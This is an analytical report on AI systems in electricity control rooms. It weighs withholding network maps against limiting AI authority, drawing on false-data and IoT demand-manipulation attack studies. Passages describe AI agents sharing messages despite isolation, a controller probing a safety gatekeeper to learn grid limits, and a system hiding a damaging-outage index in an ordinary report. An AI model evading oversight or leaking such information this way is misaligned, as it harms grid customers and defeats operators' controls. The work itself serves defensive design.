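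A controller that reads only the direct line would see an overload of 50 megawatts. If it disconnected the line, all 300 megawatts would move to the path through B and overload both of those lines. An attacker could cause this with one false reading, without capturing the controller. If the controller also read the other two lines, it could tell that a reading was wrong, since 100 and 100 do not add up to 260, but it could not tell which one from these three readings alone. It would also need to know that the lines are identical, which is a small piece of the map.

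The check fails if the map is wrong. Suppose the line from B to C has opened, but the map still shows it in service. The direct line now carries 300 megawatts, the other two lines carry nothing, and all five meters are correct. The fit still puts 100 megawatts on the path through B. The two meters that correctly read zero have the largest normalised residuals, 11.9, so the software would discard a good reading first. MISO's estimator had a similar problem in 2003, when its map omitted line outages.

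The test also finds only disagreement. A set of false readings that agree with each other and with the map produces no alarm.

### Attackers who send false readings

If an attacker needs the map to make false readings agree with one another, keeping it secret is a strong defence. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a systematic review of security research, found that most studies of false-data attacks assumed an attacker who knew the grid's entire layout and the electrical properties of its lines. It also cites Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad, who objected that a realistic attacker would lack live information, such as which circuit breakers are open, and would have physical access to few facilities.

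Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested how much a map helps an attacker, using real control-room software running a virtual network of 14 substations. When they changed a single reading on one line without adjusting the others, the software accepted an error of 20 megawatts but detected and removed errors above 30. When they used a network model to make several false readings consistent, errors of up to 150 megawatts on the same line, which had a nominal flow of 260 megawatts, raised no bad-data alarm. With an error of 200, the software's estimator no longer found a solution.

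Their model was much less complete than a live map, because it left out reactive power and the grid's current operating state. It still allowed an error at least five times as large as the one the software caught. But the second attacker also changed more readings than the first, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger error was due to knowledge. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an attacker with large resources, including detailed knowledge of the network and access to several sites.

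The false readings also affected the software's other tools. Contingency analysis gave 2 warnings with correct data and 27 when the error was 150 megawatts, so operators might have responded to dangers that did not exist. Adding meters made consistent false readings harder to produce, because an attacker would have to alter more meters. This defence strengthens the check of readings against the map and does not depend on hiding the map.

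Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2017), in *Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data*, compared an attacker who knew a whole grid with one who knew only part of it. On a 118-bus test grid, the second attacker had perfect knowledge of a 47-bus area, past records from inside that area, and no information about the rest. This attacker could still alter readings so that the control centre's response overloaded a line.

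On a smaller, 24-bus grid, the attacker with partial knowledge caused a smaller overload than the one with full knowledge. Zhang, Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited area in which this attacker could change readings. In that case, restricting access reduced the damage more clearly than restricting knowledge did.

They then took a line outside the attacker's area out of service without updating the attacker's information. The attack still caused an overload in 19 of 22 cases on the 24-bus grid and in at least 113 of 115 on the 118-bus grid. On the 24-bus grid, the attacker's forecast of the outcome became less accurate in at least 20 of the 22 cases, but this rarely prevented the overload.

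The team had cut the line ratings by about half so that some lines were already full, which made overloads easier to cause. The simulated control centre also accepted the false readings and followed a fixed calculation, with no operator who might have questioned the readings. The results show that partial knowledge can be enough for an attack to succeed, but they don't show how often one would work on a real grid.

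The 47 buses are about 40% of the test grid. In the distributed OPF benchmarks, the largest region contained a similar share of the 200-bus case. A rule that gave each AI system the map of its own region could therefore leave it with as much knowledge as this attacker had.

Zhang and colleagues also compare their attacker with neighbouring electricity markets that coordinate by exchanging information at their boundaries. The markets need to predict accurately how the neighbouring network will respond, but the attacker needs only a rough prediction, because overloading a line by somewhat more or less than planned still does damage. If this holds more widely, withholding the map worsens honest control more than it reduces the chance of successful sabotage. Similarly, an outdated map misled MISO's staff in 2003, but outdated maps were nearly always good enough for the simulated attacker.

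### Attackers who switch household devices

An attacker without a map can try to rely on scale. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker with no knowledge of the network who suddenly changes demand by controlling a large number of internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters. In their simulations, the attack caused local outages and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. A 30% rise in demand tripped every generator in a model of the western US grid, and a 1% rise in a model of the Polish grid started a cascade that affected 86% of demand.

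If those results were right, hiding the map would offer little protection, since an attacker without one could already cause a blackout. But Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, found the grid much sturdier than the earlier study had. They pointed out that its simulation of generators used a model with only nine buses and left out under-frequency load shedding. The earlier study also simulated frequency and line overloads separately, on different grids, so it didn't capture how they affect each other.

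Huang and colleagues combined the two in a model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses. Like real relays, the relays in the model waited before tripping, and the wait depended on the size of the overload. Repeating the earlier attacks caused no blackout. Stronger attacks, the largest of which assumed the attacker controlled millions of air conditioners, split the grid into separate islands or led to controlled load shedding. But the researchers concluded that a blackout of the whole grid, or even a large part of it, would be very difficult to cause.

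Under-frequency relays, which have no network map, provided much of the protection. The finding is limited because a grid that has split into islands is more vulnerable to the next failure, and because the simulation assumes that protective devices operate as their settings specify. In Spain in 2025, however, some generators disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) tested how knowledge of the grid affects this kind of attack. On a small test grid, uninformed switching caused a blackout in at most about 4% of attempts, while an attacker with extra knowledge of the grid and its current state succeeded considerably more often.

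This is the best evidence in favour of withholding the map. It comes from a 39-bus model, and the advantage might differ in size on a grid like the one Huang and colleagues used. But some advantage is plausible, because protections that can absorb a disturbance spread across the whole grid may fail against one planned to exploit the grid's weaknesses.

How much a map helps an attacker therefore depends on what else the attacker can do. Knowledge of the grid made a large difference to an attacker who could change demand but not the control centre's data, while an attacker who could alter that data needed only local knowledge. A large attack without knowledge of the grid was not enough once the simulation included the grid's protections. Every attacker in these studies could also change readings or equipment, which is a reason to limit a system's authority, whether in addition to limiting its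 view or instead of it.

### Using the map to prepare for an attack

Operators can use the same network map that helps an attacker choose where to strike to prevent the attack from causing harm. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* presents two algorithms for defending against the device-switching attack, which it calls manipulation of demand (MAD). The algorithms choose generator settings for normal operation so that no line overloads immediately after any such attack. The paper also gives methods for checking in advance whether operators could quickly clear temporary overloads by changing generation.

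For example, suppose that in the three-bus grid the generator at A costs $20 per megawatt-hour and a small generator at C costs $40. If A supplies all 300 megawatts demanded at C, the direct line carries 200, within its limit of 210. If an attacker raises demand at C by 9%, to 327 megawatts, and A supplies the increase, the line carries 218 and overloads. If the generator at C is already producing 12 megawatts, the line carries 192 before the attack and 210, its limit, after it.

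This precaution raises the cost by 4%, from $6,000 to $6,240 an hour. To choose it, the operator has to know the direct line's limit and that the line carries two-thirds of the power sent from A to C. A controller at C with only local readings would have no reason to run the expensive generator, because nothing there looks abnormal before the attack.

Route Fifty (2019), a news outlet for state and local government, reported a similar cost for the algorithms on a 39-bus model of the New England grid. Protecting against an attack that increased demand by 9% might raise costs by about 6%. It also quoted an official at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, who considered such attacks unlikely but said they could become more likely. An operator would need the network map to provide this protection, and whether it is worth paying for all year is a matter of judgement.

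A utility could let conventional software make this calculation and withhold the map from its AI system. The utility would lose little by doing this, though the AI system could not adjust those settings itself when conditions changed.

### Whether a withheld map stays withheld

An AI system that never receives the map may still learn much of it. It can infer parts of the map from measurements, absorb them in training, or piece them together from other systems' messages.

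A controller at A could infer a useful part of the three-bus map from two meters. If the direct line carries 200 megawatts when generation is 300, and 220 when generation is 330, the controller can work out that the line takes two-thirds of the power. The batteries in Liu and colleagues' simulation made a similar estimate from their own meters. Campbell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* that voltage measurements depend on both the network and its customers' demand, so publishing them can let an adversary reconstruct either.

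An inferred map is least reliable in unusual conditions. If the line from B to C opens, the direct line takes all the power, and the factor of two-thirds is wrong until the controller has enough new data to correct it. An inferred map may therefore be accurate enough for a system to do damage on an ordinary day, but not accurate enough for it to keep the grid safe after an outage that was not in its data.

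A system could also learn the map during training. The near inverter's learned rule reflected only the usual flow on its feeder, but larger models may learn far more. Campbell and colleagues describe proposals for grid foundation models, which are large models trained on data from many networks and then adapted to tasks such as forecasting and state estimation. The proposed training data include the layouts of the networks themselves. An operator can delete a map file but has no comparably simple way to remove information about one substation from a model's trained weights. Asking the model to predict how flows would change after particular line outages would give some indication of what it had learned.

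Systems can also share what they know with each other. The six areas in Yang and colleagues' simulation did so by design. In August 2026, however, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had shared messages and files during a security evaluation. Cutting the communication links might not prevent this, because controllers could learn to signal through the grid itself, as in Witsenhausen's problem.

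Withholding the map is hard to verify because an operator would have to control the system's training data, its live measurements and its contacts with other systems. All three also make the system useful.

### Releasing grid data without releasing the map

Differential privacy can be used to control the training data. Campbell and colleagues use it to produce artificial voltage records that a utility could share. They first fit a statistical model to customers' past demand, adding noise to limit what anyone can learn about a particular customer. They then draw artificial demand from the model and calculate the voltages it would cause on the real network. Only the resulting voltage records leave the utility.

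The method protects both customers' demand and the admittance matrix, which records how the buses connect and the electrical properties of the lines. The main result is that the randomness in the artificial demand already hides the matrix to a measurable degree, so the utility doesn't need to add noise to the voltages as well.

The guarantee for the matrix limits how well someone can distinguish the real network from others within a chosen distance of it, which may include versions with a line switched in or out. This is narrower than hiding the whole map. Widening the distance weakens the guarantee, and adding more noise to the artificial demand cannot fully make up for it.

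Campbell and colleagues tested the accuracy of the records on a standard 123-bus feeder with a year of demand and solar data. The distribution of the artificial voltages was much closer to the real one than with methods that relied on adding noise to the voltages. The improvement was moderate over a version that used the same artificial demand but also added noise to the voltages, and it shrank as the privacy requirement was relaxed.

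They also trained a small neural network to fill a six-hour gap in a twelve-hour voltage record. The version trained on the artificial data performed almost as well as one trained on exact data. The alternatives lost substantially more accuracy at the same level of privacy. Adding noise directly to the admittance matrix failed because the simulation software could not find a solution for the distorted grid.

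The privacy settings were weak. The comparison of voltage distributions used ε values from 25 to 200, whereas Rangwala and colleagues used 0.99. Even with ε at 25, the probability of a result can change by a factor of about 72 billion, so the guarantee rules out very little. An attacker might still find it difficult to reconstruct the network, but both of the team's evaluations measured accuracy and neither attempted a reconstruction. Releasing more days of data also uses more of the privacy budget.

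A differential privacy guarantee on a dataset carries over to any model trained on it, so a stronger version of this method could limit how much of the map ends up in a model's weights. It would not help during live operation, because a controller that regulates voltage needs the actual readings and could infer the network from them.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how much of the network an AI system sees and measures how much harm it could do. The security simulations vary the knowledge of an attacker whose behaviour the researchers specified. Yuan and colleagues varied how many readings their learned inverters shared, but they measured how well the inverters controlled voltage.

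A direct test could use a simulated grid with realistic protection and give the same AI system local readings, a regional map or the full map, with its authority held constant. In one set of runs its task would be to keep customers supplied, and in the other to disconnect as many as possible. Comparing the power lost at each level of access would show how much the map helps with each task. The system would also need time to learn from its readings before each run, because a test that began with no history would overstate how much withholding the map reduces harm.

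## Designs that separate seeing from acting

Nobody has run that experiment, but utilities and laboratories are already trying out AI systems for control rooms. Their designers have to decide without its results how much of the grid a system may see and how much it may change. Researchers and public agencies have backed three approaches: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the system, requiring proof that its actions are safe, and giving it a wide view while limiting what it can do.

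### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Developers can filter an AI system's training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. They can also build a domain-restricted system that has the knowledge and tools for one job, such as forecasting demand, and little else. Neither protection depends on the system's goals or on a supervisor noticing a problem in time.

Government cybersecurity agencies partly take this view. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones.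 They also warn that a model trained on voltage or temperature readings may keep that data, in statistical form, for longer than it would otherwise be available.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also hoped to show that supplying AI through domain-specific systems with safety guarantees would be much less risky than offering a general-purpose chat model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the page for its £59 million programme, now explains that AI advanced faster than the agency had projected, disproving its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. An attacker who can use a capable, openly available general model has little need for a restricted one.

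This setback matters less for a network map. A public model may have been trained on a lot of power engineering, but it doesn't have a particular utility's line ratings or the current state of its breakers. Filtering out general knowledge about grids would remove skills that operators need, such as contingency analysis. Withholding therefore makes most sense for data about particular sites, and it has to cover the system's live inputs as well as its training data.

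### Requiring proof of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems that come with a quantitative guarantee. Producing one takes a world model of how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification of what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation:

P(violation of the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

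The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to model everything. It should err on the side of caution where feasible.

ARIA planned to build something similar, which it calls a gatekeeper. It told funding applicants that the gatekeeper would contain a formal world model and safety specifications for one application, and would monitor other AI agents to ensure they behave safely (ARIA, 2024). The programme's then director, David Dalrymple, argued in its announcement that current techniques for reducing AI's risks have serious limitations and that nobody should rely on them alone (ARIA, 2024).

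The three-bus grid shows what a gatekeeper would do. Two-thirds of the power that A sends to C takes the direct line, which has a limit of 210 megawatts. Suppose the specification requires the line to stay within that limit for any demand at C up to 330 megawatts. If an AI system proposes running the small generator at C at 12 megawatts, the direct line could carry as much as 2/3 × (330 − 12) = 212 megawatts, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. At 15 megawatts the highest possible flow is exactly 210, so the gatekeeper accepts it. The gatekeeper only needs to check the highest demand because the flow rises with demand. The main attraction of this approach is that the result holds even if the system that proposed the plan was trying to cause an overload.

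However, the proof applies only to the model, which may be wrong. For example, if the line from B to C has opened but the map still shows it in service, the accepted plan would put 315 megawatts on the direct line when demand reached 330. A specification can also leave out the real danger. In Spain in 2025, a gatekeeper that checked only transmission voltages would have missed the overvoltage relays inside power plants.

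The gatekeeper needs the network map, but the AI system it supervises may not. A utility could give the AI system only local readings and let the gatekeeper reject any plan that would harm the wider grid. The gatekeeper's answers would still reveal some information about the network's limits. If the generator at C can run anywhere between 0 and 100 megawatts, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate the 15-megawatt threshold to within about 0.1 megawatts. A system that could make unlimited proposals might gradually learn many of these limits, so the utility would need to cap rejected proposals and investigate any system that reached the cap.

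None of this has yet led to a demonstration on a working grid. ARIA's original thesis for the programme listed balancing electricity grids as a possible early demonstration, and the current page still lists it. But ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. In May 2026 it updated the thesis to focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. Projects from the first round will run to their scheduled end.

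A related project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, is working on learned controllers for flexible demand at the edge of the grid. It attributes their lack of industrial adoption to missing safety guarantees. Instabilities found in simulations of learned voltage control are consistent with this explanation, though cost and poor communication links may also discourage operators.

### Seeing widely with limited authority

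An AI adviser could work as contingency analysis software already does, with a map of the whole region but no ability to change anything in it, leaving a person to decide what to do.

A system's authority is also easier to limit than the information it holds. A utility can list the commands a system may send, block all others and test that the block works, but it cannot do the same for what a model has learned in training. In RAND's simulation of electricity markets, limiting the size of each step stabilized the runs with many AI-equipped operators, which gives this approach some support.

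A wide view could also save money. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* argues that operators keep large safety margins because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout. Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. An adviser that can see the whole grid but has no permission to reduce the margins could point out where they are larger than necessary.

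Official guidance on how much authority to give AI follows this approach. CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory would let an AI system write outage messages to customers by itself but want human supervision of one that controls a transmission breaker.

### View and authority compared

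| | Narrow authority | Wide authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow view** | Example: a voltage regulator on one generator. Typical failure: it reaches its reactive limit, or works against other controllers. A supervisor can check its voltage and output against the schedule. | Example: a zone 3 relay on a major line. Typical failure: it disconnects an overloaded line that the region needs. A supervisor can check its settings in advance, but cannot stop the trip. |
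| **Wide view** | Example: contingency analysis software that advises operators. Typical failure: it uses an outdated map and misses a danger. A supervisor can compare its results with meters, neighbours' reports and a second tool before acting. | Example: an AI system that changes protection settings and switches equipment across a region. Typical failure: false data or a wrong model leads to harmful actions in many places at once. A supervisor can check tests, limits and logs, but few actions as they happen. |

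Withholding knowledge moves a system from the bottom row to the top, and limiting authority moves it from the right-hand column to the left. Proof of safety is meant to make the bottom-right cell acceptable, where a system has both knowledge and authority. ARIA hopes such proof would let AI work in fields that now require human oversight.

How much a supervisor can check depends more on what the system is allowed to do than on how much it can see. When its authority is narrow, a mistake usually affects little, or a person can catch it before anyone acts. Supervisors have to do most of the checking beforehand if the system has wide authority.

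A system's position in the table can also change without anyone deciding to move it. If a utility connects an adviser's output directly to the software that dispatches generators, the adviser gains authority over those generators. An AI system that only recommends relay settings has wide authority in practice if engineers install its recommendations without studying them.

### AI systems in and near control rooms

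Genie, a set of AI agents from the software company OATI, is the most advanced of the announced systems in operational use and one of the least powerful. According to Latitude Media, the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, has been piloting it. The operator processes hundreds of requests a day to take equipment out of service. Staff read each request, look up past outages and procedures, and calculate the effect on reliability. One Genie agent finds important terms in requests and flags discrepancies, another searches for similar past outages, and others write nightly reports. Genie makes recommendations, and staff still process the requests.

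OATI runs Genie in its own data centres, which already held the operator's data. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time, and OATI aimed to integrate the pilot into the operator's outage software by December. Genie mainly uses outage records, a dictionary of terms and operating procedures.

GridMind, a research system from Argonne National Laboratory, is intended to advise grid operators. It works with network models and uses language models to coordinate several agents. One schedules generation, while another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and looks for equipment that could fail and ways outages might spread. Established power-system tools produce the numerical results, which the system verifies before showing them to the user. The researchers tested it on standard grid models with several language models and report that it consistently gave correct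 results.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for responding to severe weather, rising demand and attacks on the grid. AZoM reports that they will run scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre, using a secure mix of on-site and cloud computing. The tools would combine machine learning with knowledge of physics to help people decide, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire.

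The laboratory's work supports the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme to speed up research with AI. The programme has 297 projects across many fields in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the grid tools the programme funds are meant to manage operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time.

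One project is GridFM, a foundation model that Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading with $14.2 million over three years. The target is a billion simulations a day of adding new demand to the grid, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. Participating utilities supply real operational data. Arizona State University is leading another project, a scenario-planning tool, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026).

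| System | Data it sees | Can it act? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, California | Outage requests, past outages, operating procedures | No, it recommends | Pilot in July 2025, with integration planned for December |
| GridMind, Argonne | Standard test models of grids, weather forecasts | No, it advises | Research |
| Pacific Northwest laboratory and Amazon | Test scenarios in the laboratory's operations centre | No, it supports decisions | Research |
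| GridFM, Brookhaven | Utilities' operational data and simulations | No, it analyses new demand | Research |
| Arizona State planning tool | Planning scenarios | No, it helps planners | Research |

None of these systems operates equipment, so they all belong in the left-hand column of the table of view and authority. Those that use network models are still in research. The sample is biased, though, because it includes only projects that laboratories and companies chose to announce. Small controllers with some authority are already in use and attract much less publicity. CISA and its partners note that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state.

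### What official guidance restricts

The December 2025 principles limit what AI may do more clearly than what it may see. The agencies consider AI too unreliable to make critical decisions independently in some industrial settings, and state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They want people to be able to step in wherever AI updates the logic that controls equipment, and companies to set thresholds at which a process returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Like the switching between control modes tested on a simulated feeder, this works only if the fallback is still available.

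The agencies also recommend some limits on what an AI system can see. They count network diagrams among the data that most need protection, because the diagrams stay useful to attackers for years. They warn that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack on the equipment. They prefer designs that send an AI system only the data or summaries it needs, through one-way links, without giving it a standing connection into the control network.

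A company that strictly followed all this advice would give few AI systems a full network map. But the agencies also expect AI to support operators' decisions and analyse data from a whole site, and they set no limit on how much of a network a system may see. The principles are voluntary and cover all operational technology, including water and transport, so the agencies don't weigh the N-1 rule against the risk of theft.

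Stewart and colleagues' September 2025 assessment covers only electricity. They considered ten kinds of attack on AI, such as false inputs and tampering with training data, and rated how bad the results could be for each use of AI on the grid. The ratings reflect the size and length of outages, safety, cost and several other factors. The researchers also rated the consequences of not using AI.

| Use of AI | Consequence if the AI fails or someone attacks it | Consequence of not using AI |
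|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

These ratings strongly support using AI to find faults but only weakly support autonomous control, where the possible harm from using AI is greater than the harm from going without it. They are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and Stewart and colleagues caution that the same use could rank differently at another utility. The two columns also describe fault work slightly differently. The ratings do not include probabilities, so a rare disaster and a frequent one would get the same score.

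Their recommendations mostly concern the AI's authority. A person should approve high-impact actions, every system should have an off switch, and a simple rule-based program should check the AI's proposals for violations of grid limits. This program would be a modest version of ARIA's gatekeeper, without the proof. They recommend that the AI start by making suggestions alongside human operators and gain autonomy as it earns trust.

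They recommend a wide view, with each utility keeping a "single source of truth" that combines data from the control system, customers' meters, equipment records, outages and weather. They do limit where the data is kept. They consider the public cloud suitable only for uses with low consequences, and recommend computers on site or in the field for more serious ones.

Neither document is binding. Stewart and colleagues also found that existing grid reliability standards do not fully address risks specific to AI, and that no widespread regulation covers its use in the electricity sector.

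### When operators depend on advice

An operator who approves every recommendation in effect gives the AI system the operator's authority. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Stewart and colleagues list the same risks and add that operators who can't interpret an AI's decisions may respond badly in a crisis.

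A high success rate does not remove the problem. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a system might start acting on its own in specific functions after its recommendations have proved correct 99% of the time. At that rate, a system handling 200 requests a day would make about 730 mistakes a year. If operators caught nine out of ten, 73 would get through. If months of good advice made operators less careful and they caught only half, 365 would get through. A trial of a few months may also include no serious disturbance, so the 99% might come entirely from ordinary days.

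Warnings have the opposite problem, because operators learn to ignore them. Reliability coordinators have to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, or about 1,000 times in three weeks. Suppose one of these assessments involves a real danger, and an AI system detects it but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest. The system will give about 50 false alarms and one true one, so an operator who dismissed every warning would be right 98% of the time. For this reason CISA and its partners advise companies to compare a system's false alarms with how often the real problem occurs.

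An adviser can also narrow what the operator sees. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur gave the example of an operator with 200 outages to evaluate, for whom Genie would pick out the three most important documents and the relevant paragraphs. This would save a lot of time, since staff might otherwise have to search hundreds of files. But an operator who reads only those three documents cannot notice that a fourth was important.

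The California operator's first measure of success is whether Genie reduces the time staff spend reviewing outages. On that measure alone, accepting a recommendation without reading it would count as an improvement. To test whether staff are still checking, the operator could also include some requests with known errors and record how many they catch.

GridMind's design makes some of this checking easier, since an operator can rerun the tool that produced a number. It helps less in finding omissions, because if the language model never runs a tool on a particular contingency, the operator has no number to check. The grid's regular contingency analysis therefore has to keep running separately and send its results straight to the operators.

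Human approval also takes time, which operators sometimes don't have. Todd Hay, a researcher at the Pacific Northwest laboratory, told AZoM that people cannot operate at the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. There was also no time for approval in the last 38 seconds before the Iberian blackout. For events this fast, a utility has to rely on automatic devices with limits that engineers set in advance, such as the damping controller on the Pacific DC Intertie.

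### How a read-only system can leak the map

A read-only system cannot send commands to the grid, but it may still leak information. Stewart and colleagues describe several ways attackers could exploit this. An attacker could query a fault-location model and infer a feeder's layout from its outputs, or extract the grid's layout from models trained on a utility's central data store. An attacker could also steal a power-flow model and use it to rehearse attacks offline.

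Limits on how much data a system can send would not prevent the most harmful leaks, because the most sensitive information takes up very little space. Naming any one of the 55,000 lines and transformers in the 2004 model of the Eastern Interconnection takes 16 bits, as much as two letters of text. A system that had found the most damaging outage could hide that information in an ordinary report to an accomplice or to another AI system. Whether the leak led to a blackout would then depend on what equipment the recipient could switch, as the simulated attacks on household devices indicate.

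Logging helps investigators after a leak and may discourage people from attempting one. CISA and its partners recommend recording AI systems' inputs and outputs, tracking the data that leaves, and inspecting prompts and responses for sensitive material. They also prefer one-way links, which protect the grid from incoming commands but do not protect the data in the same way, because data sent out of the control network to an AI system is then on another network that may be easier to break into.

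A utility could reduce the exposure by keeping the map inside conventional software. The AI system would send that software specific queries, as GridMind's agents do with their tools, and the utility could allow only the queries the task requires. The most sensitive results, such as a ranking of the worst outages, could go to the operator's screen without passing through the language model. The AI system would then be less useful for finding preventive measures, because it could not combine those results with its other information.

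Large shared models make such control harder. Over 150 organisations contribute to GridFM, and the Linux Foundation's energy group helps manage its open-source parts. Utilities that supply operational data will need to know whether any published part was trained on it, because nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them.

Even a system without a network model may hold sensitive information. Someone who stole Genie's outage requests would learn which lines will be out of service next week, and so when parts of the grid will have less spare capacity.
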